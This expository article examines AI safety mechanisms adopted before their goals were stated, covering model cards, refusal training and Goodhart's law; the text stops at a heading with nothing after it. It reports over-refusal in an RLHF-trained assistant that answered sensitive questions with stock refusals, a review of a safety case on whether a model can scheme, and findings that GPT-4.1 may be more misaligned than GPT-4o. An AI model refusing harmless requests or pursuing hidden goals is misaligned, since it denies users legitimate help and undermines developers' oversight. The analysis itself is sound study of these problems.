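# Safety Mechanisms in AI Adopted Before Their Goals Were Stated

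## What it means to adopt a safety tool before stating its goal

A safety mechanism for artificial intelligence (AI) is a tool, practice or document meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Since 2018, AI developers and governments have adopted several. Developers publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, tests and limits. They also train models to decline requests they consider harmful (refusal training), have people attack the systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and place detectable patterns in AI output (watermarking). A common complaint is that these mechanisms spread before anyone had said what each should achieve, for whom, and how to tell whether it worked.

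Hospitals ran into the same difficulty earlier and kept better records of it. Patients catch infections from the hands of staff, and alcohol handrub kills most of the bacteria responsible, so hospitals put up dispensers. In the Netherlands, staff cleaned their hands on 19% of the occasions when they should have. For *A nationwide inventory of the availability of alcohol-based handrub*, Leroux-Roels, van der Kooi and colleagues (2011) counted the dispensers in 24 Dutch hospitals to find out whether poor access was the reason. They found a dispenser in practically every patient room, so a manager who reported only the share of rooms with dispensers would have reported a nearly perfect result. Only about half the beds outside intensive care had a dispenser within reach, but hospitals with more bedside dispensers did not use more handrub.

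The count has some value. *Handrub dispensers per acute care hospital bed* (Kuster, Roth and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 110 Swiss hospitals and found an average of 2.4 dispensers per bed. Across hospitals of all sizes, the number of dispensers was only weakly correlated with how much handrub staff used (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). In hospitals with more than 500 beds the correlation was 0.83, though only ten hospitals were that large.

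Health services have a vocabulary for this. The Donabedian model, which AHRQ's *Types of Health Care Quality Measures* sets out for American hospitals, separates measures of structure (what a hospital has), process (what its staff do) and outcome (what happens to patients). Dispensers belong to structure, hand-cleaning to process, infections to outcome. Each step away from the outcome loses something. In a São Paulo intensive care unit, according to *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, human observers recorded compliance of 56% in one phase and 65% in another, while sensors running with no observer present recorded 40%. At the University Hospital Basel staff cleaned their hands on 93.2% of occasions but followed the full six-step technique on only 8.5%, a gap that Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Updates and future directions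 regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, call stark. (A simpler three-step technique removes microbes equally well, so the 8.5% overstates the problem.)

Some hospitals did count infections. *Hand-hygiene compliance by hospital staff and incidence of health-care-associated infections, Finland* reports that compliance at one hospital rose from 76.4% to 88.5% between 2013 and 2018 while infections fell. It also cites an earlier study elsewhere, in which compliance rose from 41.0% to 50.5% and infections on the general wards did not change, although severe infections in intensive care decreased. Compliance rose in both studies, so the compliance figures alone could not have shown how infections changed.

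The dispenser is the mechanism. The goal is the change that the mechanism should bring about and for whom, in this case fewer patients catching infections. The success criterion is a result, named in advance, that would show whether the hospital had met the goal, such as a fall of one fifth in surgical infections within a year. The decision is the choice someone will make using that result, such as whether to buy more dispensers or spend the money on training.

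### The four-part test

Anyone can put the same questions to an AI safety mechanism. On the date when an organisation adopted it, did the record contain:

1. a named problem;
2. a named user or beneficiary;
3. a success criterion;
4. a decision that depended on the result?

An answer such as "improving safety" does not name a problem, because almost anything could count as an improvement. A criterion must be one that the tool could fail to meet. The date matters because people who explain a tool's purpose afterwards tend to describe whatever it turned out to do. The record matters because outsiders cannot inspect intentions. If a developer had a clear aim but never published it, the mechanism still fails the test.

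An unclear record causes practical problems, as outside reviewers found when they examined a safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. The reviewers thought the document's purpose might affect how they should review it, so each separately considered what that purpose could be. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists 14 possible purposes, including supporting a deployment decision, setting an industry standard for evaluation and heading off regulation. DeepMind may well have known which it meant, but reviewers need to know too, because they should be far more demanding when checking support for a deployment decision than when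 reading a contribution to method.

The four requirements are also fairly ordinary. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, has evaluators state their objective, what would count as success, their audience, and which outcomes would trigger which actions. *From More to Better* (2026), on experiments with digital products, likewise holds that every metric should have a clear role in decisions, but it accepts a range of decisions. A test of one debugging task can guide the developers who fix the weakness without settling whether a coding assistant launches. That seems right, and a modest decision is enough for the fourth question as long as somebody would act differently depending on the answer.

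A mechanism can fall short in four ways, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes people adopt a tool without stating its aim. A hospital might put up dispensers because the hospital across town has them, and no one writes down what they are meant to achieve. Someone then has to supply an aim before anyone can evaluate them.

In other cases, people state several aims that need different designs. A dispenser at the door suits visitors and is easy for an inspector to see, but a nurse moving between tasks at the bedside wants one by the bed. Kuster and colleagues found that 84% of the Swiss hospitals had dispensers at room entrances and 47% had them at or near beds. A hospital can install them in both places, but an AI developer often has to choose one aim or split the tool, because a single document or training method may have to serve everybody.

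Adopters can also take up a tool without its inventor's aim. The World Health Organization recommends bedside handrub as one component of a wider strategy. A hospital that buys the dispensers and leaves out the rest has adopted only the visible part of that strategy. It would be unfair to say that such a tool never had a goal, because its inventor stated one, and readers can look for it in the original text.

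Last, an organization may state an aim but no criterion for judging whether the tool achieved it. The hospital says it wants fewer infections, and means it, but doesn't say what result would lead it to admit that the dispensers had not helped. This shortfall is the easiest to miss because the stated aim sounds complete.

A safety mechanism adopted before its goal is stated may still be useful. Organisations can also have reasons to agree on tools before aims, which are discussed with the 2023 pledges. Without a stated goal, however, the mechanism's value is hard to establish, and something else can take the goal's place.

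### Goodhart's law and metric drift

When people adopt a safety tool before stating its goal, they usually use a number in place of the goal. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* quotes the popular version, from Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People use the name Goodhart's law for both.

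Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They call the goal G and the metric M, and suppose that someone who cannot observe G selects whatever scores highest on M.

In the regressional case, the metric is the goal plus noise (M = G + noise), so selecting for high M selects for both merit and luck. If merit and luck both follow bell curves centered on zero with equal variance, something that scores 10 has an expected true value of only 5. This effect occurs with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. The players will be better than average but worse than their height suggests.

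The extremal case arises when selecting on the metric leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register, the readings stop tracking the damage. In the causal case, intervening on the metric breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the metric without improving learning. In the adversarial case, other people respond to the metric for their own reasons. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

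*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising a metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. If very large discrepancies are common enough, optimising the metric hard selects for them and harms the goal.

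Metric drift is a related problem in which people gradually replace a goal with the number they use to track it. A hospital board might start by asking about infections, adopt compliance as a convenient proxy, and after some years discuss only compliance. Because the change is in people's attention rather than in the correlation between metric and goal, it can happen while the metric is still fairly accurate. But nobody is then watching for the point at which Goodhart's law sets in.

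### How developers train a language model

A current dispute shows the law at work on AI, but following it takes some knowledge of how developers make a language model.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Its prediction error is called the pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, and lower is better. A model at this stage will continue almost any text, including harmful text. In post-training, developers adjust the model's behaviour. They may train it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which they score answers the model produces and alter its internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*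 that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Much safety training takes place at this stage, through the scores. If declining a certain kind of request earns a high score, the model will decline such requests more often. The finished model writes by repeatedly giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. Developers can also add filters outside the model that check requests and answers.

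In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Critics quickly objected to the use of perplexity. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman called it "very Goodhartable", since a developer could surely worsen a model's score while barely affecting the abilities that matter. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that one could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that this model would predict ordinary text badly. Kaplan notes that perplexity does not reflect the second stage of training at all.

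Manheim replied that most other plausible metrics would be easier to game, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Larsen and colleagues also think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. They are probably right, because a vague criterion is still subject to Goodhart's law, and gaming it is harder to detect.

### Verification without a standard

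In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, Manheim (2023) argued that verifying a model's safety was "meaningless" without a standard of safety for a given use, and that a model released without such a standard was unsafe. In engineering, designers first specify what a system must and must not do. Verification then checks the system against those requirements, so it depends on having requirements that the system could fail to meet. The maker of a metal rod, for example, can rate it for a certain load, over a certain time, within a range of temperatures, and testers can find it acceptable for one use but not for another. Manheim argued that language models had nothing like a specification, and no list of places where nobody should use them. Red-teaming could at best check for many known kinds of failure.

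Readers objected in the comments. One suggested that a car is equally safe with either of two identical rods, even if a safety standard covers only one of them. Another noted that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous, though no standard exists for bears. The most important objection for red-teaming was that people can recognise some kinds of unsafe behaviour when they see it, and can deliberately try to provoke it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tried to get dangerous behaviour out of OpenAI's GPT-4 and failed, which was some evidence, even without a safety standard, that the behaviour is hard to produce.

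Manheim conceded the point about the rod, agreeing that some things are safe despite our ignorance, and offered a narrower title: systems that no one can reasonably claim to be unsafe in specific ways cannot be claimed to be safe in those ways. He answered the point about recognition by saying that people who can recognise unsafe behaviour already have an idea of what unsafe means, and that this was all he had asked for. But in the post he had asked for a standard, ideally one with consensus behind it for a specific application, which is much more than an informal idea of danger.

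The narrower claim still holds. A tester who finds a serious fault has learned something even if no one wrote a standard first, but a tester who finds nothing has learned only that this search did not find these faults. Without a criterion, no one can say whether the search was enough. The emphasis on a given use also holds. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, argues that talk of "AI safety" treats the technology as a whole system when it is a component of one (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and still saw a need to connect what such tests aim at with the world outside them.

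One commenter worried that a standard would itself fall to Goodhart's law. Any success criterion could, which is a reason to revise criteria and to keep the goal in writing beside them. But a criterion can satisfy the four-part test without being an engineering standard. Suppose a developer promises to hold back a model if testers can extract working instructions for a nerve agent. The developer has no load rating or agreed threshold, but it has said which harm it means and what failure would look like.

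## Model cards, 2018 to 2026: one document for many readers

Model cards were the first of these mechanisms to spread, and their inventors did state their purpose. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model publish a one- or two-page record with it. The nine researchers, most of whom worked at Google, presented the proposal at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019.

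Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. By then companies were already using the systems. Trained models came with little or no documentation of where they worked badly, so a buyer could hardly have found out in advance. Mitchell and colleagues had this problem in mind when they proposed model cards, which were meant to make clear what each model was for and to reduce its use in settings that did not suit it.

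### What the inventors asked for

The proposed card has nine sections:

1. model details, such as the developer, version, licence and contact address;
2. intended use, including uses to avoid;
3. factors that may change performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting;
4. metrics, with the reasons for choosing them;
5. evaluation data;
6. training data;
7. quantitative analyses, meaning the test results;
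8. ethical considerations;
9. caveats and recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues asked for test results broken down by group. Suppose a face detector makes errors on 2% of 900 faces from one group and on 30% of 100 faces from another. Its overall error rate is 4.8%, which hides the much higher rate for the smaller group. They wanted results for each factor separately and also for combinations such as age and gender, because a combination can look bad when each factor alone looks acceptable. They recall a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which had hired many women as secretaries, all of them white, and many Black people for factory work, all of them men. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, since it hired both women and Black people.

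A sample card for a smile detector shows that the model was wrong much more often when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it gave that label to someone from another group. A developer who read this might avoid using the model on a mixed audience, or train it further on pictures of older men.

The proposal also names seven kinds of reader and states an aim for each. It contains no checks, so those in the right-hand column of this table are suggestions.

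| Reader | What the card should help them do | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| AI practitioners | Judge how well a model suits its intended use, and track it over time | Compare their predictions with its performance in use |
| Model developers | Compare models and decide how to train their own | Ask which training decisions changed |
| Software developers | Design products that use the model | Compare products built with and without a card |
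| Policymakers | Understand how a system may fail or succeed in ways that affect people | Test their understanding after reading |
| Organisations | Decide whether to adopt the technology | Compare adoption decisions made with and without a card |
| Technically informed individuals | Learn the options for adapting or constraining a model | Test whether they choose suitable options |
| People the model affects | Understand it better, or pursue remedies | Count complaints that rely on a card |

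Model cards did have a stated goal. Of the four parts of the test, the 2018 record includes a named problem and named beneficiaries. It describes decisions only in general terms, such as whether to adopt a model, and has no success criterion. Mitchell and colleagues left for future work a study of how different readers interpret and use the cards, which could have supplied that criterion.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recognizes that readers' interests can conflict. The operator of a surveillance system wants it to miss few people, while the people under surveillance want it to raise few false alarms. The paper recommends listing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized. That works for numbers, but it is harder to write two pages that both an engineer and a person refused a job can use.

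"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. It also says that formats were unlikely to become strict enough soon to prevent misleading cards, so it recommends outside audits as well. The paper assumes that a developer would publish a card only after a careful review, separate from the card, had found that the benefits of release outweighed the risks.

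### How the cards spread and grew

The format spread mainly through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A model's card supplies much of the text on its page there, and Hugging Face publishes guidance on what to include. Companies selling access to models were slower to adopt the format. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found 28 cards for commercial models through a manual search.

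In October 2022 about 43% of the models on Hugging Face had a card. By 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), the share was 67%, or about 1.2 million cards. The median length was 238 words.

The largest developers instead expanded the document, and they now usually publish a system card, a longer safety report that accompanies a major release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people often call these reports model cards too, and that in practice both kinds of card discuss the model and the system around it. Some are very long. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites pages 125 to 136 of a single system card to describe one developer's tests for dangerous biological abilities.

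As model cards grew longer, their purpose also changed. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published in April 2025, reports that an internal advisory group judged both models below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model could fail that test, which makes it closer to a success criterion than anything in the 2018 proposal. But it addresses a different problem. A hospital that learns a model cannot do much to help a weapon-maker still doesn't know whether the model works equally well for all patients.

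The original template was not designed for this use. It has a section on ethics but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated section for the safety tests and risk assessments that matter most for general-purpose models. Its section on intended use also fits such models poorly, because a chatbot has no short list of purposes that a reader can judge it against.

### What 32,111 cards contained

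*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the contents of model cards across all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a card. (The paper gives the share as 44.2%, but its counts give 42.8%.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so users were much more likely to download a documented model than that share suggests.

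Software then searched each card for keywords to identify which sections its writer had filled in. This method does not measure the quality of those sections.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model. They wrote much less about how well it worked or where it failed, the parts the inventors of model cards cared about most. Evaluation sections tended to give one figure for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that had been the point of the 2018 proposal. Only 8.1% of the sections on use discussed uses to avoid.

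The gap was also widening. The share of cards with a training section was rising by 0.2% a week, while most other sections were becoming rarer. Environmental impact sections were an exception, but about 85% of them came from tools that write part of the card automatically. Such tools would be less useful for the limitations section, where somebody has to think about how the model might go wrong.

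Most models still lack a statement of their limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) extracted machine-readable inventories for about 98,000 Hugging Face models and found that 17% had a completed limitations field and 10% a completed safety-risk field. In 2022, about 7% of all models had a limitations section, since most had no card at all. The methods differ too much to show whether documentation has improved.

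### The download trial

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to test whether adding a detailed card affects a model's downloads. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, and made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

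The analysis uses a method called difference in differences. It takes the change among the models that received cards and subtracts the change among the controls, so that a general rise or fall in traffic cancels out. In the regression

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P),

Y is a model's downloads relative to its earlier average, T is 1 for a model that received a card and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before. β₃ is the effect of the card, the extra change that appears only when T and P are both 1.

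In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change among the controls. In the first, larger batch, the new cards had no effect. Downloads rose by 2.2% with them and 2.4% without. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect there. That explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and the control models were exposed to it too. The evidence that cards raise downloads therefore comes only from the 16 models given new cards in the second batch.

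Even a solid result would be weak evidence about whether cards met their original aims. Mitchell and colleagues wanted fewer people to use models in unsuitable settings. A card that achieved this would turn some readers away and reduce downloads, but so would a confusing card. Downloads might rise because suitable users had found the model, or because a longer page looked more professional. Downloads are relevant to one minor point in the 2018 proposal, that developers would write cards partly out of self-interest, because informed users would prefer documented models.

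A test of the main aim would have to observe what readers do with the cards. Researchers could give people a task and a choice of several models, one of them known to fail on the group in question, and see whether people who were given cards avoided that model more often. This would cost more than counting downloads, which Hugging Face already does.

Researchers have continued to use popularity as a convenient outcome measure. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examines which features distinguish popular Hugging Face models, but none of its 31 features covers intended use, limitations or misuse. The researchers caught this mild case of metric drift by reading 18 popular cards themselves. They found material on these topics in 12 of the cards and suggested that future studies measure it separately from length.

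### What users wanted to know

Users' questions are a better guide to whether cards meet a need. For *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* (2025), Toma, Grewal and Bezemer collected public discussions attached to Hugging Face models between May 2022 and January 2024. After filtering, they used a language model to identify 11,278 discussions that contained questions. They drew a random sample, read 419 questions by hand and matched each to the section of Mitchell and colleagues' template where an answer would belong.

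Of the questions, 178 (42.5%) fit a section of the model card. Almost half of those were about model details such as training code, licences and how much text a model can take in. Another 38 were about intended use, though mostly in a technical sense, such as whether someone could adapt the output to their own project. One was about results for a combination of groups, and none fell under ethical considerations.

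Most of the other questions were practical. Users asked how to load or run the model (82 questions), what to do about specific errors (41), what updates to expect (36) and what hardware they needed (19). Toma and colleagues recommend adding sections on usage and hardware.

The study shows what one or two of the seven kinds of reader want, since people who post on a model's discussion page are mostly trying to make it run. Other people may still need the breakdown by group. A job applicant whom a model has rejected, for example, is unlikely to know the model's name, let alone visit its page. The recommended changes would serve the readers who post, but they would also make the card more like an instruction manual and would not help the people the model affects.

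Better cards would not have answered everything in any case. For 22 of the questions, the answer was already in the card.

### Two missing cards in spring 2025

While model cards were optional, nobody had much reason to decide what they were for. That changed when large developers promised to publish safety reports, first in the United States in 2023 and later at international summits, and critics began to check whether the developers had kept their promises.

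Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent breach of the company's promises. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, who called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests. Google denied breaking any commitment, saying that the model was still a "preview" and that the company would issue a fuller report once per model family, after general release. Fortune (2025) dates the longer report to late June.

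OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. OpenAI said it didn't publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. It advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model that did have a safety report. In May, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company's head of safety systems said that the model raised substantial safety considerations, but different ones from a frontier model's. OpenAI also launched a web page for publishing its safety results more often.

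How good these reasons are depends on what a card is for. Someone building a product needs to know a model's weaknesses from the first day of use, even if the model is labelled a "preview" or its developer also offers a stronger one. If cards exist to inform users, Google published late and OpenAI failed to publish.

If a model card's purpose is to show that a developer has checked for new and extreme dangers, OpenAI's position is much stronger, because a model weaker than others the company has already assessed is less likely to introduce them. But a less capable model may still behave worse. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 4.1*, two outside teams found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more prone to act against its developer's intentions. Google's reason is weak by this standard, because an extreme danger would begin with public access, whatever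 the company called the release. Google was already offering the model widely, including to American college students.

If a model card is meant to keep a promise, the wording of the promise determines which models need one. The 2023 pledge covered major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google had presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and a leader on common benchmarks, so Nolan and Kahn thought the pledge almost certainly covered it. GPT-4.1 probably fell outside the pledge, if OpenAI's description of it was right.

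Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states its purpose as providing "essential information" on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. It does not name a reader, so it cannot establish when the information is due. Release labels are a poor way to decide this, because a reporting duty that depends on them is easy to postpone. Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) reports that Google published technical reports only for models past the experimental stage. A footnote in a later edition of the card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, changed the March model's name from "Preview" to "Experimental". Google said it did this to distinguish two versions, which may be the only reason.

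### Scoring transparency

The best-known attempt to measure disclosure across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a model in use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

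Those averages make the trend look clearer than it is. In 2024 the researchers began accepting information that companies made public through the exercise, which produced much of the rise. In 2025 they revised the indicators and added companies that had never taken part. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

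The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, the index affects a company's behaviour only when the company risks a low rank.

A transparency score also depends on which readers' questions the scorer has in mind. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gives 45% of its score to safety evaluation and critical risks, and it puts xAI among the leaders at about 80%. Documents from the same company can look good or very poor depending on whether the reader wants safety results or an account of the whole supply chain, though the two exercises may also have covered different xAI models. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names across five leading developers' documents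 and 100 Hugging Face cards, with usage information alone under 97 headings, so even a reader who knows what to look for may struggle to find it.

Buyers can require documentation themselves. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. The average was 64%. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed to comply with the Act, scored highest at 90.5%.

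### Which laws name a reader

The EU has done the most to separate the readers. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. Developers must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products, so that they can understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a Model Documentation Form that marks who should receive each item. Under the four-part test, the Act names readers and, for companies building on the model, a purpose and something they must do with the information. It leaves out most of the people a model affects, because the form is not public. Wan and colleagues find that companies that have signed the code score slightly higher on the Transparency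 Index, though more open companies may have been more likely to sign.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card or model card, when they deploy a new one. According to a legislative finding reproduced in the *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) dataset of safety rules, the reporting should provide "the government and the public with timely and accurate information". The finding identifies two readers and a broad purpose, protecting the public, but not what either reader should be able to decide. The law does help with timing, because a developer that must report at each deployment of a new model would find it hard to defend reporting only once per model family.

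Neither law defines what would make the documents successful. An authority can check that a developer has completed a form or published a report, but nobody has to record whether a company that read the form chose a more suitable model.

### What system cards omit

A long report can still lack what its readers need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' accounts of chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM. All the reports were weak on examples of test material and on the conditions under which testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Readers checking a safety claim need to know those conditions, because a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try very hard to draw it out.

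Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review of one of 2026's main system cards, concludes that the card overstates how far others can verify its results and understates how serious some declines in safety were. It finds similar limitations in system cards from OpenAI and Google, and credits Anthropic with saying more than either about possible leaks of test questions into training data.

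In two studies, the missing information would mainly have helped people other than the developer and its customers. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 cards for models that write code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. The cards concentrated on five aspects of data and model governance and contained little on six others, mostly social and labour matters. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, have even less safety documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index in which only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers disclosed capabilities much more readily.

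Readers often cannot see such gaps, because a document does not list what its writer left out. *Evaluation Cards* presents software that combines test results, test descriptions and model information into one record and flags what is missing. The software has processed 101,843 results for 5,816 models. *Evaluation Cards* also criticises earlier formats for ignoring that readers have different questions about the same evidence, so its software shows the record in separate modes for researchers and for other readers.

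## Refusal training from 2021: declining requests as a measure of safety

Unlike a model card, which only describes a model, refusal training changes it. Much of this work goes back to Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper describes these criteria as "subtle and ambiguous" and likely to conflict, for instance when a user wants help with something harmful, but developers still had to express harmlessness as a number to train a model.

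### How a model learns to refuse

In the most direct method, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a suitable refusal, and trains the model to predict the refusal, much as it learned to predict other text. The refusal can contain a statement ("I can't help with that"), a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request, or both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on these variants. Those trained only on rationales answered more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, perhaps because a model can easily learn to answer any alarming word with a stock phrase.

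Developers also train on human preferences. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic did this:

1. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and tried to provoke harmful answers. At each turn they saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one. In separate conversations they asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer. The core dataset held about 42,000 comparisons for harm and 44,000 for helpfulness.
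2. Anthropic trained a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer people would prefer. (For harm, that meant the answer the worker had not chosen.) It gives each answer a score r. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means about 73%.
3. Anthropic used the score as the reward when it trained the assistant by reinforcement learning.

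By the last step, the preference model's score has replaced human judgement. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) also replaced the human comparisons for harm with comparisons made by an AI.

Bai and colleagues found that many early versions of their assistant gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They explain that "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and that a model can learn when to say it far more easily than it can learn to be helpful. Since the workers had picked out the worse answers, the data gave little guidance on what an excellent answer to a harmful request would look like. This resembles the extremal case of Goodhart's law, because training pushed harmlessness scores to the top of the range that the comparisons covered, where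 a higher score no longer meant a better assistant.

Bai and colleagues would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. (Safe completions, a later training method, come closer to this.) They partly fixed over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. So a leading developer had described over-refusal and proposed a cause for it months before ChatGPT was released.

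### Four aims behind one label

Bai and colleagues say they wanted to test training methods, "not to define or prescribe" what harmless means, so they mostly let the crowdworkers decide. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a company that trains a product this way adopts the intuitions of a small group of people it often disagrees with. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

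Published papers state several aims. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) mentions reducing the harms that models cause in the real world, although that project included no harmlessness training. Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to get the model to help with harmful plans, such as a bank robbery, and to use toxic language, which is a different problem. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the aim was compliance with company policy. The report says that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and handled sensitive requests in line with policy 29% more often.

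None of these papers gives protecting the company as a reason for refusal training, though the motive is easy to imagine. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, points out that developers avoid bad press by stopping a model from producing "dangerous" information.

These aims can require different answers to the same request, as the following illustration shows.

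| Aim | A moderator wants a list of slurs for a filter | A shopkeeper asks how shoplifters operate | A user wants an email urging a colleague to open a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent real harm | Answer | Answer | Depends on what the link opens |
| Avoid offensive text | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| Follow company policy | Depends on whether the policy exempts moderators | Answer, if the policy allows crime prevention | Refuse only if the user mentions phishing |
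| Protect the company | Refuse, because a screenshot would look bad | Perhaps refuse, in case a thief is asking | Answer, because nobody is likely to trace it |

A single label hides differences between kinds of harm. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instructs an AI judge to check whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice carelessly. The judge answers yes or no, so a rude joke and working instructions for a bomb would both get a yes.

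### How refusal became the score

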